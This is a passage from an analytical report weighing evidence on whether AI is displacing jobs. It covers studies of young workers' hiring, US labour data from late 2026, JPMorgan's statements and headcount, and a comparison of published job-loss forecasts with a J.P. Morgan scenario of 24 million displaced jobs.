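Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found a similar decline using a Census Bureau database that links employees to their employers. Tucker compared industries within each state by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Employment in less exposed industries stayed stable.

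Tucker also found that backfill hires, which replace workers who have left, dropped suddenly for young workers around ChatGPT's release, compared with older workers in the same industries. This is the closest any of these records come to measuring attrition directly. The speed of the drop is a little suspicious, though, because few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months. Some managers may have hired less because they expected AI to be useful, or had other reasons to be cautious that winter.

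By early 2025 the hiring rate for young workers in exposed industries had largely recovered, but their employment hadn't. If a firm with 100 young workers hires 30 a year, its hiring rate is 30%. If it shrinks to 88 young workers and hires 26, the rate is again about 30%, but four fewer people get a job each year.

*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, uses the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Layoffs of young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI hadn't increased, but the share of people entering the labour force who found such a job in their first month had fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023. If every missing job had left somebody unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be only 0.1 percentage points higher.

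Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger compared employers instead of occupations, using American résumés and job advertisements to study firms that adopted generative AI and firms that didn't. According to the summary of their results in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), junior employment fell relative to senior employment at the adopters, mostly because those firms slowed junior hiring. But firms that adopt AI early may also differ in other ways. For example, a company might both buy AI and stop hiring graduates because it is trying to cut costs.

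Dallas Fed research published in September 2026 tracked Texas employers that advertised jobs throughout the study period. Employers whose postings before ChatGPT's release were for occupations more exposed to AI had cut their postings by 5% to 6% by mid-2024 and by 8% to 9% by early 2026. Postings for exposed occupations fell by a similar amount across all employers, so existing firms seem to have reduced their demand for workers rather than lost ground to new companies that need fewer people.

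Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study of California unemployment insurance claims, in which Hyman, von Wachter and others found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. Nationally, employers gave AI as a reason for under 5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management.

Freelancers don't hold permanent posts that could be left vacant, so clients can replace them immediately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. Other research found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

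### Pay and experience

Davis's Dallas Fed study, *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, found wages rising in exposed occupations that reward experience. But average wages can be misleading here, because they also rise when a company stops hiring juniors. Suppose a department has ten juniors on $50,000 and ten seniors on $100,000, for an average of $75,000. If four juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises to about $81,000 without anyone getting a raise.

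The ADP records track the same people over time. Among employees who stayed at the same firm, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay after inflation had grown slightly more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure. The records exclude bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in finance and technology, but so far employers seem to have adjusted hiring much more than pay.

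### Why some studies find little or nothing

Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory found limited evidence in March 2026 that AI had affected employment across broad groups of occupations, the Miami Herald reports. Anthropic sells AI and might prefer that conclusion, but independent researchers have reached a similar one. In an April update, Yale's Budget Lab found no substantial acceleration in disruption. Between 2022 and early 2026, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed, according to an analysis that J.P. Morgan Wealth Management cites.

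These results are consistent with the studies of young workers, who are too few to change the totals much. The Anthropic economists also found that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to find a job in an exposed occupation, with no similar change for older workers.

Unemployment figures also record people under their last occupation. If a computer science graduate works in a café, loses that job and can't find work as a programmer, the survey will count them as an unemployed café worker. Atkinson and Yamco avoided unemployment rates by occupation for this reason. A fall in graduate hiring could even raise unemployment in the least exposed occupations, so the comparison of 0.77 with 0.85 is weak evidence against the idea that AI is displacing workers because employers leave posts unfilled.

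Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use in 11 exposed occupations to official Danish records of pay and hours, and found average effects close to zero about two years after ChatGPT's release. Denmark's records cover nearly everyone, so the result doesn't depend on which companies use a particular payroll provider. But comparing workers who use chatbots with workers who don't includes only people who have jobs, so it can't show how many others would have had jobs without chatbots. The surveys also took place in 2023 and 2024, before companies had capable AI agents.

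### Other reasons for hiring fewer graduates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. In *Looking for the Ladder*, two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet, challenge the idea that AI is eliminating entry-level jobs for graduates and argue for interest rates as an alternative explanation. Higher rates make companies cautious about expanding, and the easiest hires to cut are those they haven't made yet.

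In reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's past sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap between the most and least exposed young workers stayed at about 18 percentage points. They acknowledge that their sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly captures goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected offices. Using a different method, Tucker estimated that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative losses through mid-2025.

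The end of the pandemic hiring boom is a harder problem. Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that the decline had already begun when ChatGPT came out. The ADP data show the same thing. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen by 30 points.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the first 13 points of that fall only undid the boom, returning exposed jobs to their earlier relative level by November 2022. A simple correction should have ended there, but the decline continued for another 17 points. This reply is good but incomplete, because a firm that hired too many people in 2021 still employs many of them, now with five years' experience, and may need few graduates for some time.

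A tax change hit software companies in the same year. From 2022, American firms had to spread the deduction for domestic research, including programmers' salaries, over five years. A startup with $1 million of sales and $1 million of programming costs made no profit but could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000. This surely discouraged some hiring. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the same gap when they excluded computer occupations, and only a slightly smaller one when they excluded technology firms. Congress also restored the immediate deduction in July 2025, and the gap has widened since.

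Companies may have moved junior work abroad, or hired fewer beginners because remote staff find it harder to train them. Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to AI explained much less of the change in hiring once they accounted for remote work. The New York Fed attributed 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work in a June 2026 post that IntuitionLabs quotes.

Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, even among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk. Remote work and offshoring can't easily explain that pattern. Adjusting for remote work reduces the overall gap in the ADP data only from 18 points to about 15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think Lambert and Schindler reached a different conclusion because they used online profiles and job postings.

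Adjusting for education narrows the gap the most, to 9 points. Young graduates may have learned less during the pandemic, or employers may want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be why employers want fewer, since it is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach. These explanations are hard to separate statistically because exposed jobs so often require degrees. At most 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations have a degree.

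On these estimates, AI could plausibly explain some of the gap, perhaps half or more, but nobody has yet isolated its effect. Some of the decline probably isn't specific to any occupation. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* describes an across-the-board hiring slowdown that hurts all young workers.

Higher Ed Dive reports that economists Rodgers and Kassens describe the United States as a "low-hire, low-fire" economy and link growing demand for AI skills to about a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24. They measure that demand by counting job advertisements that ask for AI skills. According to CIO Dive, they explain that this measure doesn't show whether employers use AI to do the work.

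### American hiring at the end of 2026

American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, although economists had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Revisions cut another 78,000 jobs from the totals for September and October. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year.

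Weak payrolls could mean that employers can't find workers. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics takes that view and calls the jobs report "awesomely strong". Pay data suggests otherwise, because hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, and employers who were short of staff would normally offer more. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to interest rates and inflation as the pressures on employers.

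The industries that lost jobs in November also don't fit the scenario. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000, transport and warehousing 13,000 and government 12,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI.

Vacancy records fit the scenario even less than payroll records do. Employers had 7.7 million openings in October, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) reports that those openings made up 4.6% of all jobs, filled and vacant, the highest share since May 2024. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two industries with many jobs exposed to AI.

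Employers advertised more jobs but didn't hire more people. In October they hired at a monthly rate of 3.4% of payrolls, the same as in September, and laid off 1%, which is close to a record low. AI may have made vacancies a worse guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a finding by Wiles and Horton that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

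If the scenario were already under way, it would show up much more clearly in total payrolls than in the hiring rate. If two-thirds of the displaced jobs were in the United States, employers would fill about 270,000 fewer posts a month. That would lower the hiring rate only from about 3.4% to 3.2%, which could pass for an ordinary fluctuation. But other employers would have to create 270,000 jobs a month just to keep total payrolls steady.

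### Jobs that leave no record

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) explains that the official vacancy survey counts positions open on the last business day of the month. When a manager uses AI instead of replacing someone who quits, the survey records a departure but no opening, and when a company drops a plan to expand, the survey records neither.

Private counts of job advertisements have the same shortcoming, and one advertisement can represent 50 jobs or none. Researchers therefore have to estimate the missing jobs by comparing groups of workers, and the estimate depends on the comparison. If young people who can't get office work become care assistants instead, employment rises in the less exposed group. The 19% gap then counts the same person twice, once as a missing office worker and once as an extra care assistant.

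A fall in graduate hiring doesn't show that the scenario is happening, because any company that wants to shrink slightly will hire fewer beginners. The table lists some patterns that would distinguish the scenario from small cutbacks.

| What to look at | Ordinary hiring slowdown | Displacement by AI | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs with the weakest hiring | Those most sensitive to interest rates or weak demand | Those where AI does the work itself | Hiring has slowed everywhere, and more for young people in exposed jobs |
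| Sales at firms that hire less | Weak | Steady or growing | The ADP records don't include sales |
| Replacement of people who leave | Recovers when demand does | Stays low | Fell for young workers after late 2022 |
| Experienced workers | Fewer openings in most fields | Fewer openings in exposed fields as AI improves | No comparable gap by June 2026 |

Sales data would be the most informative. An insurer that handles more claims each year with fewer new recruits has found another way to do the work, while one that handles fewer claims may need fewer people. Researchers can't yet tell from the ADP data which is more common, because ADP removes its clients' names before they see the records, so they can't match a firm's hiring to its sales or AI spending.

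## What employers say and do, with JPMorgan as a case

Payroll records rarely show why a manager left a post unfilled, so it helps to ask employers too. If half of companies' AI spending goes toward replacing labour, as the scenario assumes, many executives should already be planning to hire fewer people, even if few have cut hiring yet.

### What executives expect

Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% on average over the next three years.

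If American employers cut their roughly 160 million payroll jobs by the 0.7% that executives expect, 1.1 million jobs would go over three years, or about 370,000 a year. In the scenario, AI displaces 3.2 million American jobs a year if two-thirds of the losses are in the United States, and about 900,000 if the American share is 19%. Both figures are much higher than executives expect. But executives were estimating the net change at their firms, while the scenario's figures are gross losses, most of which could come after the three years executives were asked about.

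The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%. On those figures, a little over half of the productivity gain would go into producing more, and the rest into employing fewer people. The bank's assumption of one half is a similar share, but of spending rather than of a productivity gain. A company could spend very little on AI and still use most of the productivity gain to employ fewer people.

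For its 2026 report on AI in business, Deloitte asked 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries how they were changing their approach to staff because of AI. According to BenefitsPRO, 53% said they were teaching employees more about AI and 48% said they were designing retraining programmes. Fewer were redesigning career paths (33%) or reorganising around the way people use AI (30%).

These answers suggest that most companies haven't yet made the changes that would let them manage with far fewer people, but they don't show that companies intend to keep everyone. An insurer can train its claims handlers to use AI and also stop replacing those who leave, though the training would probably have to come first.

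The study by KPMG India and the Confederation of Indian Industry has the same limitation. It found that 93% of business leaders plan to deploy AI agents alongside staff and 59% already automate workflows, according to *JPMorgan warns 24mn white-collar jobs face AI disruption over 5 years*. Suppose a call centre introduces AI agents and lets its staff fall from 100 to 80 as people leave. Its manager could truthfully say that the AI agents work alongside staff, and so could a manager who kept all 100. The 93% is also a share of leaders, so a company that plans one small trial counts as much as one that plans to automate a whole department.

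Testing the bank's assumption directly would require a survey of how much of each company's AI budget pays for work it would otherwise have hired people to do. Many finance departments would struggle to answer, because a single subscription may help one employee write better reports and also make it unnecessary to hire another.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. In 2025, employers cited AI for about 55,000 of 1.2 million announced cuts, or under 5%, the share that J.P. Morgan Asset Management reports. Those 55,000 cuts are less than 2% of the 3.2 million American jobs that the two-thirds version of the scenario would displace each year.

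The count leaves out unfilled posts and may include cuts that AI didn't cause. A company that lays off staff to pay for data centres might cite AI, even though no software has taken over their work.

Block, an American payments company, cut about 40% of its workforce in February 2026 and argued that AI tools let a much smaller company do as much. But its workforce had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2023, so it might have made large cuts anyway. Its share price jumped after the announcement, which gives other executives a reason to attribute their own layoffs to AI.

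The forecasting firm Oxford Economics made this objection more generally in January 2026. It suspected that some companies were presenting layoffs as good news about technology when the real cause was weak demand or earlier over-hiring. It reasoned that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per remaining worker should be growing faster, and it found no sign of this. This is a good argument against a large national effect, but it can't rule out an effect at a particular company.

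### What Dimon has said about JPMorgan's staff

JPMorgan Chase is a useful case because its executives often talk about AI and jobs, and it publishes its headcount every quarter. In January 2026 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the bank would probably employ fewer people in five years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Jamie Dimon says society should start preparing for AI job displacement*). His forecast covers the same length of time as the scenario, and anyone will be able to check it against the bank's published headcount.

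In February he went further, telling investors that "we have displaced people from AI" and that the bank had offered them other jobs, according to the transcript of his question session at JPMorgan Chase's *2026 Company Update* (2026). He also described "huge redeployment plans", which he thought the bank would have to expand.

Dimon gave his best-known number on 14 July, when an analyst asked whether banks could follow Block's example. He replied that there had been "discrete areas where we did reduce jobs by 30% or 40%", with most of the people offered jobs elsewhere, according to the transcript in AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 JPMorgan Chase & Co Earnings Call* (2026). He didn't name the areas, give their size or say how much of the reduction came from AI.

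The headline of The Next Web's *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs* describes the discrete areas as "some JPMorgan divisions", which suggests something much bigger. A discrete area could be a single team. The bank has only three main business divisions, and a 30% cut in any of them would very probably show up in its total headcount.

For example, an area of 500 people that shrank by 40% would lose 200 jobs, or 0.06% of the bank's staff. Dimon said about 50 of the bank's nearly 1,000 uses of AI were really important. If each of those 50 had removed 200 jobs, the total would be 10,000, or about 3% of the staff. That would be substantial, but nothing he said implies cuts that widespread.

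Mary Callahan Erdoes, who runs JPMorgan's asset and wealth management business, told investors that 200 people used to read and compare documents of more than 50 pages for a review of internal controls. Her staff built an AI tool for the job, and the bank then identified another 3,000 to 5,000 employees who could use it, BenefitsPRO reports. Erdoes presented this as relief from dull work, but automating this kind of frequent, standard task also lets a large team manage with fewer people.

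Redeployment can spare employees from dismissal even when the number of jobs falls. Suppose the tool lets the bank move 80 of the 200 reviewers into vacancies elsewhere in the bank. Nobody is dismissed, but 80 outside applicants don't get those vacancies, and the bank needs 80 fewer people. Under the scenario, these would count as 80 displaced jobs. Employees may also be offered jobs that they don't want or that pay less, and Dimon didn't say how many people accepted their offers.

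The Next Web reports that JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, described the bank's spending on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, as trivial and expected it to remain so through the end of 2026. If AI led to the bank's cuts, running it probably cost much less than the $50,000 per replaced job in the scenario. But token spending excludes the cost of data preparation and of the engineers who build the tools.

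### Different audiences

The day after the July call, Dimon said people should stop being "breathless" about AI job losses, as Revell (2026) reports in *Dimon urges calm over fear about AI's impact on jobs*. He argued that technology had created new jobs in the past, and said that JPMorgan retrained and redeployed workers rather than cutting headcount. This is consistent with what he had told analysts, since some areas can shrink while the whole bank grows. But each statement on its own gives a very different impression of what the bank was doing.

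Executives' statements about staffing reach shareholders, employees and politicians at once. Shareholders want lower costs, while employees want secure jobs. A promise to redeploy staff appeals to both and still lets JPMorgan Chase hire fewer people. In her letter for 2025, the bank's chief operating officer wrote that "the goal is not fewer headcount", but conceded that headcount would probably fall in certain jobs.

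Dimon's views on government policy have also varied with the occasion. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in Davos he said he would welcome a ban on mass AI layoffs "if we have to do that to save society". A month later he told a bank analyst that he "wasn't talking about banning layoffs". He said he had been discussing what society should do if, for example, automation put 2 million truck drivers out of work at once, and that the automation might be phased in over five years. That would be 400,000 jobs a year, an eighth of the annual American losses in the two-thirds version of the scenario. He added that he wasn't predicting this would happen.

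Other bank chiefs also expect cuts. *Bankerna varnar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Jane Fraser of Citigroup has said her bank will no longer need some roles, and that Bill Winters of Standard Chartered described the change as replacing lower-value human capital with investment. These remarks are reasonable evidence that executives are thinking about replacing workers, but poor evidence of how much replacement will happen, because an executive can easily drop a plan that proves too difficult.

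Competition might push companies to replace people whatever their executives prefer. On the July call, Dimon said the benefits of AI would go to customers rather than to JPMorgan, because other banks were using it too and smaller ones could buy similar tools from technology suppliers. If rivals use AI to cut their prices, a bank that keeps more staff than it needs will either lose customers or earn less. But lower prices could also bring the industry more business, and with it some new jobs.

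### What the headcount shows

So far JPMorgan has kept growing. The table combines year-end figures from JPMorgan Chase's annual report with June figures from its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing to the American financial regulator.

| Date | Employees | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 309,926 | |
| December 2024 | 317,233 | +2.4% |
| December 2025 | 318,512 | +0.4% |
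| June 2026 | 320,560 | +1.1% |

Growth slowed sharply in 2025, when the bank told managers to live within their means. The bank wanted managers to stop automatically hiring whenever they had a problem, but Barnum said in his presentation at JPMorgan Chase's *2026 Company Update* (2026) that this was not "a crude hiring freeze". Client-facing staff grew and technology staff grew slightly, while operations and support functions shrank.

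This is very close to how displacement happens in the scenario, but ordinary cost control could have been the reason. In 2026 the bank relaxed the policy and budgeted for more technology staff, even though it had doubled the number of generative AI tools in use. If AI had been the main reason for the slowdown, hiring should have slowed further.

Any estimate of how many jobs JPMorgan has displaced depends on how its headcount would otherwise have changed. If headcount had kept growing at its 2024 rate, the bank would have had about 328,500 employees in June 2026, roughly 8,000 more than it did. If it had grown at its 2025 rate, the bank would have had about 1,400 fewer than it did. The bank's published figures aren't enough to determine which comparison is right.

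JPMorgan's revenue growth is weak evidence of AI's effect on its staffing. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was about 15% higher than a year earlier, excluding one-off gains on Visa shares and other investments, while headcount was only 1.1% higher. But trading revenue rose 35%, which Dimon credited to "very high prices and very high volumes" in the markets, and a bank can earn far more from a busy market without adding many people.

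A better measure is the number of customer accounts per operations employee in the consumer bank, which rose 6% in a year. With that gain, the bank could serve the same number of accounts with nearly 6% fewer operations staff. BenefitsPRO attributes the increase directly to technology, but Barnum presented it as one example of productivity and didn't say how much came from AI.

Employees report larger savings from the bank's in-house AI system. Dimon said 150,000 people use it each week and think it saves them about four hours a week. That is 600,000 hours a week, the working time of 15,000 full-time employees, or nearly 5% of the staff. But the bank doesn't treat those hours as a reduction in headcount, and it excludes them from its calculations of the return on AI projects because they are too vague. If JPMorgan can't tell how much labour its own system replaces, a survey of other companies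 is unlikely to produce a reliable replacement share.

The bank also expects to need more of some kinds of employee. In May, Dimon said it would probably hire fewer bankers and more AI specialists. The following month it was hiring Tahir Zafar, who led AI strategy outside Japan for the Japanese bank Nomura, according to *JPMorgan poaches Nomura's international AI strategy chief* (Herrera, 2026). JPMorgan also planned to open more than 160 branches during the year.

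In October, Pablo Garnica, who heads J.P. Morgan's private-banking business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said he expected to have more advisers for wealthy clients despite AI, as Muff (2026) reports in *J.P. Morgan vil hyre flere private banking-rådgivere trods kunstig intelligens*. Wealthy clients may value a person they know, and an adviser who spends less time preparing for meetings can serve more clients. Dimon's prediction of a smaller bank will come true only if cuts elsewhere exceed this hiring. In the first half of 2026, the bank's headcount grew by about 2,000.

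## How the figure compares with other forecasts

Published forecasts of AI's effect on jobs range from a small net gain worldwide to a net loss of 25 million jobs in the United States alone, partly because they measure different things over different periods. As a share of jobs per year, the scenario's worldwide figure is fairly typical, but the version that places two-thirds of the losses in the United States is close to the top of the range.

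### Forecasts that start from tasks

*Gen-AI* (2024), a study by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), first rated occupations on exposure, meaning how much the work overlaps with what AI can do. It then rated them on complementarity, meaning how likely AI is to help the worker rather than take over. Judges and telemarketers are both exposed, but AI is more likely to help judges than replace them, because few countries would let software sentence people. The study found that 40% of jobs worldwide were exposed. In rich countries the share was about 60%, and roughly half of those exposed jobs had low complementarity. The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, was still using the 40% and 60% figures in January 2026.

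The IMF estimates that AI could displace 30% of American jobs but less than 13% of Indian ones, according to Chase. The estimate has no timeframe, so converting it to a yearly rate would require guessing how quickly employers will act.

Goldman Sachs estimates job losses from AI by looking at how many jobs disappeared when earlier technologies raised productivity. According to 赵's *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, each 1% gain in productivity increased total job losses by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points and reduced hiring by about 0.2 points. The bank's economists expect AI to raise productivity by 15% once companies have widely adopted it. Multiplying by 15 gives losses of 7.5% to 9%, plus about 3% from slower hiring.

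Goldman's latest forecast, from October 2026, uses the top of that range. In it, AI displaces up to 9% of workers and slower hiring reduces employment by another 3% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In June, Joseph Briggs, co-head of the bank's global economics team, said on a Goldman Sachs podcast that 9% would be 15 million American workers over ten years. The J.P. Morgan scenario includes jobs that employers never fill, so the closest comparison is with the full 12%, or 1.2% a year.

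Goldman's earlier forecast was 6% to 7%, both in August 2025 and in a January paper that Fortune (2026) covered. Goldman expected the same 15% productivity gain then, but it has since changed whom it counts. The Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* explains that the new method includes everyone whom automation pushes out of a job, rather than only those who become unemployed. Someone who moves straight into another job now counts. The increase therefore doesn't mean that Goldman expects AI to be more powerful or to spread faster.

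The method treats one large productivity gain as 15 small ones. That may understate the damage, because a displaced clerk can find work at another office more easily when only a few offices are automating.

Goldman also studied 25 occupations that past technology hit especially hard, including proofreaders, file clerks and travel agents. Employment in them fell by an average of 25% in five years, and by nearly 60% among photo processors. In the two-thirds version of the J.P. Morgan scenario, American knowledge workers as a whole would lose 23% of their jobs, roughly the same share as those 25 occupations lost, which is a strong reason to doubt that version. The worldwide loss of 6.5% is much easier to reconcile with past job losses.

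In 17 of the same 25 occupations, a higher rate of departures contributed more to the decline in jobs than reduced hiring did, which raises a question about the bank's emphasis on unfilled posts. Payroll data for young workers since 2022 show the opposite pattern. But Goldman's measure of departures includes people who quit, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that employers dismissed more staff.

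### How fast displacement is happening now

Goldman's estimate of the current pace of job loss is far below the pace its own forecast implies. In April it calculated that AI was eliminating about 16,000 US jobs a month, net of gains, according to *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 0.12% of payrolls a year. Goldman's forecast of 15 million workers displaced in ten years implies an average of 125,000 a month, and the two-thirds version of the J.P. Morgan scenario implies about 267,000. Both of these averages are gross, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, but either forecast would require a large acceleration.

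The latest figures don't show displacement on that scale. In October, Goldman found that job growth in the industries most exposed to AI had run about 10,000 below its long-term trend over three months, and that hiring for AI-related construction had largely made up for it. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a December count of 208,000 layoffs blamed on AI and 319,000 construction jobs at data centres. The construction jobs help the national total, but few of them will go to displaced office workers, and many will end when the buildings open.

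Briggs expects the acceleration to come in a recession. The share of Americans in routine jobs has stayed fairly stable when the economy was growing and fallen in downturns, without recovering afterward. In the 25 occupations, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. If he is right, a few years with little displacement would be weak evidence about the five-year total, and the scenario's steady rate of 1.3% a year would not reliably predict losses in any particular year.

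### What employers and AI developers expect

For its *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,000 employers with 14 million workers between them, then applied their expectations to 1.2 billion formal jobs worldwide. It forecast that all causes together would displace 92 million jobs by 2030 and create 170 million, for a net gain of 78 million. The 2023 edition had forecast a net loss of 14 million by 2027, but for a smaller set of 673 million jobs, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

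AI and related information technology accounted for only 9 million of the displaced jobs and 11 million of the new ones. J.P. Morgan's 24 million is more than two and a half times that displacement figure. The employers answered in 2024, before most of them had seen AI agents at work, but about 40% already expected to cut staff where AI could automate tasks. They also know more about their own plans than about jobs that new companies might create.

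Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, is much more pessimistic. He warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, and he repeated the entry-level forecast in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He bases it on how quickly models are improving and how many kinds of mental work they can do, which leaves displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move into. He sees unreleased models before economists do, but he has no special knowledge of how quickly companies such as insurers will reorganise their work.

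J.P. Morgan Private Bank calculated that unemployment of 10% to 20% would mean 10 million to 25 million net job losses if nothing offset them. Losing half of the entry-level jobs would account for 10 million only if the United States had 20 million such jobs, or 28% of its knowledge workers, and for 25 million only if it had 50 million. The unemployment forecast therefore implies that many experienced people would lose their jobs too, or that lower consumer spending would cause further losses elsewhere.

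The rise in unemployment also depends on how long people stay out of work. Even if all 3.2 million Americans displaced each year in the two-thirds version became unemployed, they would have to look for work for about three years before they added 10 million to the number of unemployed. Goldman expects most displaced workers to find another job within a year, so it forecasts a rise in unemployment of less than one percentage point, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*. Goldman and Amodei disagree about how long displaced workers will be out of work at least as much as about how many jobs AI will take over.

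### Models that include new jobs

Economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model how demand for labour falls when machines take over people's tasks and rises when people take up new ones. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they estimated that between 1947 and 1987 automation reduced American demand for labour by 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%, nearly offsetting the loss. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only half as much, 0.35%. These estimates measure demand for labour rather than jobs.

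Goldman expects job creation to keep pace with displacement again. The American economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million, so 5% more job creation would absorb the 1.5 million workers a year whom Goldman expects AI to displace. The two-thirds version of the J.P. Morgan scenario would require about 11% more job creation. That increase would have to last five years, and many of the new jobs would have to suit former office workers.

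Acemoglu expects net losses in routine jobs over the next five years, according to the Miami Herald. J.P. Morgan's strategists point instead to the internet, which they credit with creating nearly 20 million jobs. Their April note gives two figures for the number of workers the internet displaced, about 6 million and 3.5 million, which works out to roughly three to six new jobs for each displaced worker. Those changes took place over decades, so companies and workers had time to adjust.

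### The estimates on one scale

Each yearly rate in the table is the published total divided by the number of years the estimate covers. The row for Amodei assumes that unemployment takes the full five years to reach his range.

| Estimate | Jobs counted | Period | Gross or net | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan scenario, worldwide | Knowledge jobs | 5 years | Gross | −1.3% |
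| J.P. Morgan scenario, two-thirds in the US | US payrolls | 5 years | Gross | −2.0% |
| J.P. Morgan scenario, one-third in the US | US payrolls | 5 years | Gross | −1.0% |
| J.P. Morgan, early 2024 | US jobs | 20 years | Gross | −0.75% |
| Goldman Sachs, October 2026 | US workers | 10 years | Gross | −0.9%, or −1.2% with slower hiring |
| World Economic Forum, AI only | Formal jobs worldwide | 5 years | Gross | −0.15% |
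| World Economic Forum, AI only | Formal jobs worldwide | 5 years | Net | +0.03% |
| Executives in four countries, 2026 | Jobs at their firms | 3 years | Net | −0.2% |
| Amodei's unemployment range | US payrolls | 5 years | Net | −1.3% to −3.1% |

The first row looks more severe than it is because it counts only knowledge jobs. If all 15 million workers in Goldman's forecast were American knowledge workers, that group would lose 2.1% of its jobs a year, compared with 4.5% in the two-thirds version of the J.P. Morgan scenario. The total effect of that version on American jobs is nearly as large as that of Goldman's forecast with slower hiring included, but it occurs in half the time.

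### How the bank's own estimates changed

In early 2024, J.P. Morgan halved the IMF's 30% figure to estimate that AI would automate 15% of American jobs in 20 years. Fifteen percent of today's 160 million payroll jobs is 24 million, which matches the five-year scenario's figure by coincidence. Chase says automating 15% of jobs would raise productivity by about 17.5%, roughly the gain if 85 people did the work of 100.

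In August 2025, Jacob Manoukian predicted "violent task churn" and cited research estimating that at most 2.5% of jobs were at risk at the time, but he also expected productivity growth to follow quickly. According to *AI will spark ‘violent task churn’ in the economy* (Ma, 2025), productivity took 61 years to rise after the steam engine appeared and 15 years after computers did, and the bank expected it to take less than seven years with AI.

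In early 2026 the bank still expected gradual change. J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *Why AI might strain the economy before it booms* put the peak of the productivity gains toward the end of the decade. In April the strategists used a test case of 10 million American jobs displaced over ten years, and noted that this would far outpace earlier transitions, which had displaced 200,000 to 300,000 workers a year. Seven months later, the two-thirds version of the scenario had 3.2 million jobs displaced a year, compared with 1 million a year in the test case.

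The bank still thought AI was more likely to change tasks than eliminate them, so its opinion about jobs had barely changed, but it now expected far more investment. In 2024 it expected AI capital spending to rise by a total of about $400 billion over five years. By November 2026 it put that spending at about $800 billion in a single year. This change would hardly affect an estimate that starts from vulnerable jobs, but it translates into millions of displaced workers in one that starts from the revenue needed to pay for data centres.

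The increase from 0.75% to 2% of American jobs a year also depends on the assumption that two-thirds of the 24 million jobs are American. If only a quarter were, the new scenario would displace 0.75% of American payrolls a year, the same as the 2024 calculation. The change in method and the two-thirds assumption therefore explain the higher figure better than any new pessimism about workers.

### Which assumptions the critics would change

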